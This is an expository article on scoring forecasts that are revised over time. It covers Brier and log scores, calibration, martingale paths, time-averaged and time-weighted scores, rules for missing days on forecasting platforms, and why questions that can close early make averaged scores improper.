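# Scoring Forecasts That Are Revised Over Time

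## Probability paths and the basic tools for judging forecasts

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Weather services, election modellers, banks and now language models routinely issue such forecasts, and many revise them over time. The forecast chance of rain next Saturday may be 35% on Monday, 50% on Wednesday and 90% on Friday night, because new measurements come in. Lin, Sheng and Goel (2021), in *Probability Paths and the Structure of Predictions over Time*, call such a sequence a probability path. It contains all the probabilities that one forecaster gives for one event, from the first forecast until the question resolves, meaning the outcome is known. A path may hold hundreds of numbers, but there is only one outcome to check them against.

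### Three verdicts on one game

*The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) opens with the National Basketball Association (NBA) game between the Chicago Bulls and the Los Angeles Lakers on 5 November 2019. The sports network ESPN publishes a live win probability during each game. The favourite started at 71.2%. This was presumably the Lakers, since CBS Sports' *Bulls vs. Lakers* describes the Bulls as seven-point underdogs, which would put the Bulls at 28.8%. Late in the third of the four quarters, the Bulls led 85–67 and their win probability reached 96.9%, but they lost 112–118.

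A rough measure of error is the squared difference between the Bulls' probability and the outcome, which counts as 0 because they lost. The first value, 28.8%, has an error of 0.083, which is respectable, since always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The highest value has an error of 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. The last value, when time had run out and the Bulls were six points behind, has an error of essentially zero.

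The first, last and worst values are all unfair summaries of a forecast. The last value rewards waiting, because by then the scoreboard makes the winner obvious. The first value leaves out everything the forecaster did during the game. The worst value is the one that fans and journalists remember, and its flaw is harder to see because it comes from picking the value after learning who lost. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner calculated how often perfectly calibrated forecasts would give the eventual loser a high probability of winning. As long as neither team starts above 90%, the eventual loser reaches 90% at some point in about 11% of games. Over the 8,276 NBA games in their data, perfectly calibrated forecasts would produce roughly 900 such collapses.

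### One event forecast often, many events forecast once

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, distinguish rolling-event from fixed-event forecast sequences. In a rolling-event sequence, each forecast concerns a new event, such as rain today, then rain tomorrow. In a fixed-event sequence, every forecast concerns the same event. A probability path is a fixed-event sequence, but statisticians have mostly studied rolling-event sequences, and the standard tools come from that work.

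The difference matters because a single outcome can hardly refute a probability. Kram (2026), in *NBA Finals Game 4*, describes a starker collapse than Chicago's, in which the San Antonio Spurs were given a 99.6% chance of winning with 9:33 left and lost to the New York Knicks by a point. Events with a 1 in 250 chance do sometimes happen, and one game cannot show whether the right figure was 1 in 250 or 1 in 20. More forecasts of the same game do not help much, because they all share one result. The median NBA game in Pipping-Gamón and Wyner's data has 466 updates, and the full set has almost 3.9 million updates but only 8,276 outcomes.

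### Scoring a single forecast

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The Brier score of a forecast q is then

(q − y)²

and lower is better. It is the error measure used above for the Bulls. Some authors add up the squared gaps over all the options, "happens" and "does not happen" alike, which doubles the score of a yes/no forecast. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) follows this convention, which was Brier's own and runs from 0 to 2. On the more common scale used here the range is 0 to 1 and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

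The Brier score's main virtue is that nobody can improve their expected score by misstating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability p but states q. The expected score is

p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the last line is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when q = p. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. The second term, p(1 − p), does not depend on what the forecaster states. It is the score an honest forecaster should expect, and it measures how uncertain the event is, from zero when the outcome is certain to 0.25 when p = 50%.

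Plausible alternatives fail this test. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) gives the example of absolute error, |q − y|. A forecaster who believes 70% and states it expects an error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Stating 100% lowers the expected error to 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Counting right and wrong calls is proper but not strictly proper. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, the score depends only on which side of the threshold a forecast falls, so 51% and 99% earn the same score.

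The log score, which the statistician I. J. Good introduced in 1952, is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not, while 50% scores −0.69 either way. With base-2 logarithms, the units are bits. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) also interprets the sum of a forecaster's log scores, if the events are independent, as the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the entire set of outcomes.

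The Brier score and the log score treat forecasts near 0 and 1 very differently. A forecaster who declares an event impossible and then sees it happen gets a Brier score of 1, which an average over many questions can absorb. The log score is minus infinity, and so is any average that includes it. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the rules on an event whose true probability is 0.001. Under the Brier score, forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.0019 lose the same amount in expectation, relative to forecasting the true probability, because they are equally far from it. Under the log score, the lower forecast loses about five times as much as the higher one. Which behaviour is preferable depends on how much worse it is to miss an earthquake than to raise a false alarm.

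### Calibration and skill

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose someone says 70% about 100 separate events. If about 70 of them happen, the forecaster is calibrated at that level; if 55 happen, the forecasts were too confident. This check needs many forecasts, because with only ten at 70%, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see exactly seven events happen just 27% of the time.

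A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every morning is calibrated but gives no help in telling wet days from dry ones. Suppose a second forecaster says 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest, and it rains on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. This forecaster is also calibrated, but has an average Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast. Skill is how much better one forecaster scores than another, or than a simple baseline. Here it can be stated as a gap of 0.09 or as a 36% reduction in the baseline's score. The baseline has to suit the place. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, someone who always says 2% scores about 0.02, so 0.16 would be a poor score there.

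A third forecaster sorts the days just as well as the second but says 90% and 10% instead of 80% and 20%. The average score worsens from 0.16 to 0.17. The extra 0.01 is (0.9 − 0.8)², the same penalty for misstating a probability as in the algebra above, though here the misstatement is an honest mistake. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) describes the general result that the expected value of any strictly proper score contains a separate term for imperfect calibration. A good score therefore requires both calibration and the ability to tell one day from another.

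### Why the expected next forecast equals the present one

So far each forecast has been considered separately. A small example shows what changes when a forecaster revises a forecast. On Monday the forecaster gives an event a 50% chance. On Tuesday news arrives that is equally likely to be good or bad, and the forecaster raises the forecast to 80% or lowers it to 20%. On Wednesday the event either happens, with the probability stated on Tuesday, or does not. Four paths are possible.

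| Tuesday's forecast | Event | Share of all cases | Brier score of Monday's forecast | Brier score of Tuesday's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | happens | 40% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 80% | does not happen | 10% | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 20% | happens | 10% | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 20% | does not happen | 40% | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Tuesday's forecast scores 0.16 on average, so the news is useful. But in one case out of five, the revision makes the score much worse, even though the forecaster responded to the news perfectly.

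On Monday the forecaster does not know whether Tuesday's forecast will be 80% or 20%, but does know that the average is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, which is Monday's forecast. If good news were more likely, say 70% to 30%, the average would be 62%, and the forecaster should already say 62% on Monday. Monday's forecast reflects everything the forecaster knows, so only news the forecaster cannot foresee can change it, and the expected change is zero.

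Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. This also holds for the last step. From 80%, the path goes to 100% with probability 0.8 and to 0% with probability 0.2, so the expected value is still 80%.

The property doesn't determine how large the revisions are. Lin and colleagues collected week-ahead rain forecasts for Australian cities that all began near 35%. The average was still about 35% on every later day, in both summer and winter. Individual summer paths rose and fell from day to day, while winter paths mostly changed little until just before the date. Someone planning a picnic therefore has reason to wait for the next forecast in summer but little reason to in winter.

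The martingale property also explains the 11% of games in which the loser once stood at 90%. Suppose a game starts level and we follow one team's probability until it first reaches 90% or the game ends. If the probability moves without jumps, the team must pass 90% to win, so each path stops at either 90% or 0. Revisions have no predictable direction, so the average stopping value is still 50%, and the share of paths that reach 90% must be 0.5 / 0.9, or 55.6%. The team wins 50% of games, all of them among those paths, so it reaches 90% and loses in the remaining 5.6%. The opponent does the same in another 5.6%, which brings the total to about 11%. For any level x at or above the favourite's starting probability, the share of games in which the loser once stood at x is 1/x − 1, wherever the game started. For Chicago's 96.9%, that is 3.2%, or about one game in 31. These figures are upper limits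 for a calibrated published feed, because a feed that updates in steps can skip over a peak.

One condition behind these results is that the forecaster's own probabilities are right, because the average on Monday is weighted by what the forecaster believes about Tuesday. If a forecaster thinks good and bad news are equally likely, but good news comes 70% of the time, their forecasts will be perfectly consistent and still drift upwards more often than not. Lai and colleagues describe a similar limit on a theorem that the statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982. The theorem shows that coherent forecasters must expect to be calibrated in the long run, but that expectation depends on their own beliefs about the world.

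Wilkinson and Ferro's other condition is that the information behind each forecast must include the information behind all the earlier ones. Suppose the forecaster in the example hears good news on Tuesday and moves to 80%, then forgets it and returns to 50% on Wednesday morning, before the event. Checked one day at a time, these forecasts look calibrated. Half of the events given 50% on Wednesday happen, and so do 80% of the events given 80% on Tuesday. Yet anybody who saw 80% on Tuesday could have predicted a fall of 30 points. Wilkinson and Ferro therefore require a stronger form of calibration, in which each forecast matches the frequency of the event given the whole path up to that moment. They prove that a path meets this standard if and only if it is a martingale once the outcome is added as its final entry.

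The martingale property requires a forecaster to remember earlier information but not to seek out new information. A forecaster who never reads the news and says 50% on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday morning also produces a martingale, with a Brier score of 0.25 each time.

### What one can ask of a path

The Brier and log scores measure how accurate a probability path was at a given moment, but they do not determine which moment to score. Between revisions, a forecaster's latest forecast is treated as their current view and is called the standing forecast. If two people both have standing forecasts of 80% on the eve of an event, but one has held that forecast for a month and the other for an hour, crediting the earlier forecaster requires averaging the score over the whole time the question is open.

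Calibration can also vary with how far ahead a forecast is made. Events given an 80% chance an hour ahead may happen 80% of the time, while events given an 80% chance a week ahead happen only 65% of the time. A check that pools all the forecasts can hide this difference.

Revisions can also be too large or too small. A forecaster who moves from 50% on Monday to either 95% or 5% after Tuesday's news has not broken the rule on Monday, since the two average to 50%. But the event happens in only 80% of the cases given 95%, so those forecasts fall by 15 points on average when the question resolves. A forecaster who moves only to 60% or 40% on the same news makes the opposite error, and after good news the forecast still has 20 points to rise on average. Both errors show up in the revisions, as a predictable next step or as too much or too little movement overall, and statisticians have built tests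 for each.

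## Averaging a score over the life of a question

A time-averaged score credits a forecaster for being right early. To compute it, a scorer applies the Brier or log score to the standing forecast on every day the question is open and takes the mean. The scorer also needs a record of when the forecaster made each revision.

### Scoring every day

Suppose a question is open for nine days. A forecaster says 80% on the first day and changes to 40% on the seventh, and the event does not happen. The 80% forecast stands for six days and has a Brier score of 0.64 on each of them. The 40% forecast stands for three days and has a score of 0.16 on each. The time-averaged score is

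(6 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.16) / 9 = 0.48.

Carrying each forecast forward until the forecaster replaces it keeps forecasters from improving their scores by resubmitting the same number. If the scorer instead averaged the scores of the submitted forecasts, this forecaster would get 0.40, and could improve that to 0.28 by entering 40% again on the eighth and ninth days. The time-averaged score would stay at 0.48, because the repeated entries do not change the standing forecast on any day.

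The unit of time can be shorter than a day. The public forecasting website Metaculus records the exact time of each forecast, and its *Scores FAQ* explains that a forecast that stands for an hour counts 1/24 as much as one that stands for a day.

A time average of a proper score is also proper. Stating one's true probability gives the best expected score on each day, so doing it every day gives the best expected average. This holds as long as the outcome does not affect how much each day counts, a condition that fails when a question can end early.

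When there are many questions, the scorer also has to average across them. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe the method used in a four-year tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The organisers averaged the daily scores within each question, then averaged those results across questions. Pooling all the daily scores would have made a question open for 200 days count 20 times as much as one open for ten.

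### Days before the first forecast

Each competing team in IARPA's tournament had to forecast every open question every day. Individual volunteers join a question when they like, so the scorer needs a rule for the days before their first forecast. The rule matters because forecasting usually gets easier as the outcome approaches.

Suppose a question is open for ten days and the event happens. One forecaster puts the probability at 60% for the first five days, a less informed one puts it at 52%, and both put it at 90% from day 6 on. The other forecasters average a Brier score of 0.20 over the first five days and 0.06 over the last five. Each of the two can start forecasting on day 1 or wait until day 6.

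| Rule for missing days | Starts on day 1 with 60% | Starts on day 1 with 52% | Waits until day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.085 | 0.120 | 0.010 |
| Fill in the others' average score | 0.085 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| Fill in the score of a 50% forecast | 0.085 | 0.120 | 0.130 |
| Fill in the worst possible score | 0.085 | 0.120 | 0.505 |

If the scorer leaves the missing days out, both forecasters gain a great deal by waiting. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, reviewed 22 studies of human forecasters and classed 19 as using this plain average. The same flaw affects which questions forecasters choose to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, because even someone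 who knows that probability exactly would expect to score worse than 0.16.

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won IARPA's tournament, filled the gaps with the group's scores. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule, now known as the mean daily Brier score. For each day before a volunteer's first forecast on a question, the project entered the average score of the volunteers forecasting it under the same experimental conditions. A volunteer who skipped a question got the group's average for every day. Forecasters therefore gain by starting as soon as they think they can beat the average. In the table, the forecaster who thinks 60% should start at once and the one who thinks 52% should wait. The disease-forecasting platform in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* also filled the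 gaps, using the median score of the active forecasters.

Schuler and colleagues object that a late starter benefits from other people's work, since the group's average improves as news comes in. They propose filling the gaps with the score of a 50% forecast, which favours starting as soon as one knows anything. The earlier *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) filled them with the worst possible score. That penalises waiting heavily, but someone who knows nothing can avoid the penalty by entering 50% on the first day, so much of the difference between forecasters would come from who remembered to do that.

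Metaculus scores the missing days as zero. A raw Brier or log score of zero is perfect, so the zero makes sense only after the scorer has subtracted something. Metaculus subtracts one of two things. Its Baseline score for a yes/no question compares the forecast with 50%. If p is the probability given to what happened, the score works out as

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

so 50% earns 0, certainty earns 100 if correct, and 20% on what happened earns −132. In Metaculus's example, a question is open for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster who does nothing on the first day, then says 40%, 70% and 80% on the second, third and fifth days, scores 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, an average of +27.

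The Peer score is instead 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each of the others'. If three people forecast 90%, 70% and 50% and the event happens, their Peer scores are +42, +4 and −46. These scores must add up to zero, because every point one forecaster gains over another is a point the other loses.

These zeros create the same incentives as two of the rules in the table. A 50% forecast would earn a Baseline score of zero, and a forecaster exactly as good as the others would earn a Peer score of zero. Subtracting 0.13, the others' average score over the ten days, from every entry in the table's second row leaves the gaps between the entries unchanged. *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which AI agents forecast replayed world events, also uses both kinds of zero. An agent working alone scores zero until its first forecast, and when several agents compete, each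 day's score is relative to the other agents with forecasts on that question.

A late start therefore helps a forecaster who is worse than the others. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann give the example of two people who both say 25% about an event that happens, one for two days and the other only for the last day. The person who forecast for both days scores worse relative to the group. They think this person should rank higher, because the first day was harder to forecast. But anybody relying on this person's forecasts would have been misled for twice as long.

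### Copying the crowd, coverage and spot scores

A forecaster can easily get a Peer score above zero by copying the crowd's average forecast. Suppose two people forecast 60% and 100% and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0, which average 0.08. Their average forecast, 80%, gets a better score of 0.04. Sempere and Lawsen prove that under the Brier score, the average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. Someone who knows nothing about a question therefore has an incentive to copy the crowd's average rather than not forecast. The crowd then responds more slowly to news, because people who copy it on many questions seldom return to revise their forecasts.

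Metaculus confirms that its combined forecast has a positive Peer score, and it hides this forecast at first on many tournament questions. It also measures coverage, the share of a question's life during which a person has a standing forecast. Someone who starts halfway through has 50% coverage. In Metaculus tournaments before March 2024, a prize depended on the exponential of the total score multiplied by average coverage, so halving coverage halved this product if the total score stayed the same. The hidden period could count for half or even all of the coverage, however short it was.

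Metaculus's current tournament rules need no separate coverage term because they add up a forecaster's Peer scores over all questions, and missing days already count as zeros in that sum. Metaculus divides the prize money in proportion to the square of the sum, so a forecaster with twice the total gets four times the money. Adding scores instead of averaging them also removes a reason to avoid easy questions. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster is sure that the event will not happen, the most they can gain over the crowd on the Brier score is 0.05², or 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen point out that this gain would lower a good forecaster's average but still increase their sum.

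Metaculus also calculates spot scores, which count only the forecast standing at one fixed moment, usually when the crowd's forecast is revealed. Coverage is then either 100% or 0%, and forecasters get no credit for having held a view longer. The score can depend heavily on the moment chosen. In the nine-day example, the spot score would be 0.64 on day 6 and 0.16 on day 7.

### Should later errors count more?

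An equal-weight average treats an error on the last day like an error on the first. Schuler and colleagues think this is wrong. As information accumulates, forecasting becomes easier, so an error near the end is a worse sign than one at the beginning. They argue that somebody who starts wrong and ends right has learned, while somebody who starts right and ends wrong was probably lucky at first. Their time-weighted Brier score gives each day t a weight w that rises over time:

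Σ wₜ (qₜ − y)² / Σ wₜ

Here qₜ is the standing forecast on day t, y is the outcome, and a day without a forecast gets the score of a 50% forecast. In the linear version the weight is the number of the day. In the nine-day example, the six days at 80% have a total weight of 21 and the three days at 40% have a total weight of 24, so the score is

(21 × 0.64 + 24 × 0.16) / 45 = 0.384.

If the forecaster had said 40% for the first three days and 80% for the last six, the linear score would be 0.576. The equal-weight average is 0.48 in both cases. The weights can also follow other curves, such as exponential growth. If they grow by a factor of about 2.7 each day, the last day of a long question gets about 63% of the total weight, so the result is close to a spot score at the end.

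To compare the rules, Schuler and colleagues simulated tournaments in which they knew each forecaster's true ability, and measured how closely each score correlated with it. They ran 1,000 tournaments in each of 16 set-ups, with 200 forecasters answering ten questions over 90 days. The questions became easier with time, and some forecasters started late. All the scores that counted missing days did better than the plain average. Those scores differed little from one another on average, but the ones with linear, square-root and logistic weights gave more consistent results from one tournament to the next.

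That advantage comes from an assumption in the simulation that forecasters with more ability also tend to start earlier and revise more. When Schuler and colleagues removed the links between these traits, the time-weighted scores no longer beat the plain average. They attribute this to the weighted scores picking up ability partly from when people start. If able forecasters don't start earlier than others, the information about start times is noise.

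They then applied the scores to IARPA's tournament records, with 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions, and regressed the scores on one another. The resulting coefficients work roughly like correlations. The plain average had coefficients of only 0.63 to 0.69 with the other scores, which all count the missing days and had coefficients of 0.94 to 1.00 with each other. The coefficient between the linear time-weighted score and an equal-weight score with 50% for the missing days was 0.99. Forecasters' relative standing therefore depends a good deal on whether missing days count, and very little on whether later days count more.

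Some conclusions about how to improve forecasters also changed. Probability training and teamwork were both associated with slightly better results on the plain average, but not on the other scores. Schuler and colleagues suggest this may be because training and meetings take time and so delay forecasts.

Their case for the linear weights over the other scores rests mainly on the superforecasters, the top 2% of each season, whom the project placed in teams together. The coefficient for belonging to one of these teams, where a negative number means better forecasts, was −0.85 with the linear score, −0.78 with the equal-weight score that uses 50% for the missing days, and −0.56 with the plain average. But a wider gap between superforecasters and others need not mean that a score measures ability better. Atanasov and colleagues report that superforecasters working in teams made 5.1 forecasts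 per question, against 2.0 for the forecasters in their main sample. A score that puts most weight on the final weeks will favour people who keep returning to a question, whatever their reason for doing so.

One can also argue for giving early forecasts more weight. Someone who has to order vaccines three months before a possible outbreak gets no help from a forecast that becomes accurate only in the final week. Schuler and colleagues reply that an early forecast that was right by luck will be followed by others that are wrong by luck, so in the long run only forecasters with real ability help people decide well. That is a reason to judge forecasters on many questions, but not to give early days less weight. Weights that fall over time would also give a proper score, provided the scorer sets them in advance. Late forecasting is easier, but that doesn't settle how to weight the days, because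 a Peer score already compares forecasters who face the same difficulty on the same day.

The right weights depend on what the score is for. Rising weights suit a scorer who wants to know whether forecasters keep up with the news. But a user who must decide on a known date needs accuracy on that date, however easy or hard the question is to forecast then. If all users decide on the same day, a spot score on that day is enough.

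### Frequent, small revisions

Atanasov and colleagues used the Good Judgment Project's records to study the revising habits of accurate forecasters. They studied 515 people who had each revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. On average these people made two forecasts per question, the initial one and one revision, and a typical revision changed the forecast by 20 percentage points. The researchers split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured revising habits in one half and accuracy in the other, and repeated this 50 times.

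The most accurate group made frequent, small revisions. Its average Brier score was 0.29 on the scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.43 for the group that made few, large revisions. The habits were also very stable. The correlation between the two halves was 0.98 for how often a person revised and 0.75 for accuracy scores. This makes the habits useful for spotting good forecasters before many of their questions have resolved.

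The scoring method could produce part of this result. Two forecasters might each give an event a 30% chance of happening within 90 days. One never changes the forecast, while the other lowers it steadily towards zero as the days pass without the event. If it never happens, the time-averaged Brier score is 0.09 for the first forecaster and about 0.03 for the second. The second forecaster is right to lower the number, because less time remains for the event to happen. But this only requires knowing how much time is left, and it produces the same pattern of frequent, small revisions.

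Opportunities for this were common, since timing mattered and the event did not happen on 73% of the questions. When Atanasov and colleagues analysed these deadline questions separately, the link between frequency of revision and accuracy was similar in the two groups, with coefficients of −0.053 and −0.045. The link between small revisions and accuracy was 0.087 on the deadline questions and 0.028 on the rest, where it was not statistically significant. The comparison is rough because only 165 forecasters had answered enough of the remaining questions, and because Atanasov and colleagues sorted the questions by an outcome that nobody knew in advance.

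Forecasters can also make small revisions because their first forecast was good. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who began at 10% needs to move only 10 points to reach the right answer, while one who began at 70% needs to move 70. People who made small revisions did have more accurate first forecasts, and this result does not depend on carrying forecasts forward. How often people revised was not linked to the accuracy of their first forecast, but it was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last. People who revise often are likely to make their last forecast later, when the question is easier, so Atanasov and colleagues also ran an analysis that adjusted for the timing of each forecast. Frequent revisers still did better.

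They also tested whether smaller revisions would have helped, by recalculating everyone's last forecast as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the Brier scores up to 4% worse, and larger ones improved them by about 0.3%. If anything, forecasters revised slightly too little.

The larger analysis by Schuler and colleagues helps to separate revision size from revision frequency. The size of revisions had a coefficient of 0.24 to 0.28 with every score they tried, including the plain average, so that link does not come from the rule for missing days. The link between frequency and accuracy was very small at most, and it depended on whether the score counted those days. Frequent revising probably does help, but some of its apparent benefit comes from carrying forecasts forward, which penalizes people who stop paying attention.

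### Separating calibration from discrimination

A time-averaged score says how accurate a forecaster was but not why. For forecasts made once, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the average Brier score into three parts:

average score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the overall frequency of the event. Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the event then happens. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. In the rain example, the overconfident forecaster's score of 0.17 is 0.25 for uncertainty, plus 0.01 for miscalibration, minus 0.09 for discrimination.

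Murphy's formula gives every forecast the same weight and assumes that all the forecasts concern one kind of event. Merkle and Hartman extended it to tournaments where neither is true. If there are J questions and a question is open for n days, each of its daily forecasts gets a weight of 1/(J × n). The method then groups forecasts of about the same value and calculates how often the event happened in each group, counting each daily forecast by its weight. For a yes/no event,

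average score = o(1 − o) + Σ Wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ Wₖ(oₖ − o)²

where o is the weighted frequency of the event over all forecasts, and Wₖ, fₖ and oₖ are the total weight, the forecast and the weighted frequency in group k.

Mixing different questions also makes an option's frequency meaningless, unlike the frequency of rain, because "option A" may mean a coup in one question and a rise in share prices in the next. Merkle and Hartman shuffle the order of the options within each question many times, calculate the three parts each time and average the results. They also add dummy options with zero probability so that the same formula works for questions with two options and questions with five.

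The method was tested on four forecasting systems from IARPA's tournament, each of which had made 8,968 daily forecasts on the same 76 questions. Each score is the sum, over all of a question's options, of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome.

| System | Discrimination (higher is better) | Miscalibration (lower is better) | Average daily score |
|---|---|---|---|
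| 1 | 0.607 | 0.198 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.597 | 0.149 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.573 | 0.138 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.553 | 0.136 | 0.349 |

Systems 1 and 4 have almost the same average score but different weaknesses. System 1 was the best at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, which a statistical adjustment might fix. System 4 had the best-calibrated probabilities but was worse at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones, and such an adjustment can't fix that because it adds no information.

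Atanasov and colleagues also divided their scores into these parts. The gap between people who made frequent, small revisions and those who made few, large ones was 0.14. About 0.12 of it came from better discrimination and about 0.02 from better calibration, so the first group scored better mainly because they had a better idea of what would happen.

The extended method cannot handle missing forecasts, so when volunteers make the forecasts, the scorer must first fill in the gaps, and the rule used to fill them affects all three parts. The 8,968 forecasts per system are less evidence than they may seem because they share only 76 outcomes. A system that gives 90% for four months to one event that never happens can badly distort the observed frequency in its 90% group. The intervals around Merkle and Hartman's results reflect the shuffling of the options, not how much the results would change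 with a different set of 76 questions.

### The order of the forecasts

In the nine-day example, the forecaster said 80% for six days and 40% for three, and the average score was 0.48. The same nine daily forecasts give 0.48 in any order. The forecaster could have revised once after important news, or jumped back and forth between 80% and 40% for no reason, so that anyone watching would learn to expect each fall to reverse.

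Rising weights distinguish early errors from late ones, but they do not solve this problem. With linear weights, a path that is at 40% on days 4, 5 and 6 gets the same score as one that is at 40% on days 1, 5 and 9, although the first dips once and the second keeps changing direction. Each term in the sum combines the outcome with the forecast from only one day, so the revisions between days cannot affect the score separately, whatever weights the scorer chooses.

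## Questions that can end early

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. Organisers usually close such a question as soon as the event happens, so it can end early only if the answer is yes. Averaging a forecaster's score over the days the question was open then gives each day more weight when the question ends early. The time-averaged score is therefore not proper, and forecasters can improve their expected score by initially reporting a probability higher than they believe.

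### A two-day example

Suppose a question is open for at most two days. The event has a 20% chance of happening on day one and, if it has not happened, a 25% chance on day two. The true probability on the morning of day one is therefore

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

A forecaster states a probability q on the first morning and, if the question is still open, another the next morning. How much day one counts toward the final score depends on how the scorer averages.

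| What happens | Chance | Share of day one, averaging over open days | Share of day one, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event on day one | 20% | 1 | 1/2 |
| Event on day two | 20% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No event | 60% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Brier score of the first forecast is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. Averaging over open days, its expected contribution to the final score is

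0.2 × (1 − q)² + 0.2 × ½ × (1 − q)² + 0.6 × ½ × q²

= 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.3q².

The expression a(1 − q)² + bq² is smallest at q = a/(a + b), which here is 50%. Stating 50% gives an expected contribution of 0.150, compared with 0.156 for the honest forecast of 40%.

If each day's share is one half whatever happens, the contribution becomes

0.2(1 − q)² + 0.3q²,

which is smallest at 0.2/0.5, or 40%. Honesty now gives 0.120 and a forecast of 50% gives 0.125.

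On day two, the best forecast is the true 25% under both methods, because a question that reaches day two has been open for two days whether or not the event then happens.

### How large the distortion can be

The same calculation works for any day on any question. Let p be the true probability, w the average weight the day receives when the event happens, and v its average weight when it does not. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is

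pw / (pw + (1 − p)v).

When w and v are equal, this is p. In the two-day example, w is 0.75 and v is 0.5. A question such as "will the minister stay in office until June?" has the opposite problem. It can end early only with a no, so early forecasts that are too low get the best expected score. An election or a match with a fixed date does not have this problem.

Sempere and Lawsen give a more extreme case. An event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves no. The first two weeks count for the whole average score if the answer is yes, but only 2/52 of it if the answer is no. The forecast with the best expected score for those weeks is therefore 74%.

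They also consider a forecaster who gives an event a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance after that. They calculate that this forecaster should state 99.86%, but they entered 1 instead of 0.01 for the belief. The correct figure is about 88%, which still makes an unlikely event look likely. Sempere and Lawsen note that a question about nuclear war, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, might have had this structure.

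The log score has the same flaw. In an example from Metaculus, Alex has a performance review this week and a 20% chance of failing it and being fired on the spot. If Alex passes, there is a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast that Alex will be fired by then is 24% this week and 5% after a passed review. When scores are averaged over the days the question is open, this forecast has an expected Baseline score of +36, while forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards has an expected score of +68. By the formula above, the forecast for this week with the highest expected score would be about 93%.

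### Fixing the weights in advance

The problem can be fixed by setting each day's weight when the question opens and giving the days after an early resolution a score that does not depend on the forecast. Metaculus scores those days as zero, keeps them in the average up to the scheduled closing date, and calls this score truncation. Under this rule, the honest strategy in Alex's example earns +56 and the exaggerated one earns +48. Sempere and Lawsen recommend the same fix, although they call it "do not truncate the participation rate".

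The average is then proper because each day works like a separate question whose weight nobody can influence. Days after resolution can score zero or any other value that the forecaster's numbers cannot change. But the scorer cannot carry the last forecast forward to the deadline. In the two-day example, an event on day one would then give the first forecast both days' weight, and the best first-day forecast would again be 50%.

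The value used to fill the remaining days affects comparisons between people who answered different questions. Raw Brier scores of zero make everyone whose questions ended early look better than they should, while zeros on Metaculus's Baseline scale make early successes look small. Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens after one week of a year-long question earns +85 for that week and about +1.6 overall. Someone who says 10% all year about an event that never happens earns +85. Sempere and Lawsen report that new Metaculus users were often surprised by this. Forecasters still lose nothing in expectation by being honest, but a single score is an even weaker measure than usual of how well they did.

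### Good Judgment Open and its relatives

Sempere and Lawsen mainly criticized Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that multiplied a forecaster's average Brier score by their participation rate, its equivalent of coverage on Metaculus. The rate counted only the days a question was open, so the result was the same as the open-days average. If a question scheduled for 100 days closed after ten, a forecaster who participated on all ten days got a rate of 100% instead of 10%.

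The site's leaderboard score also subtracted the median forecaster's score on each day. The formula Schuler and colleagues set out in 2020 adds up these daily differences and divides by the number of days on which people could forecast the question. The same exaggerated forecast still gives the best expected result after this subtraction, because one forecaster's number hardly changes the median.

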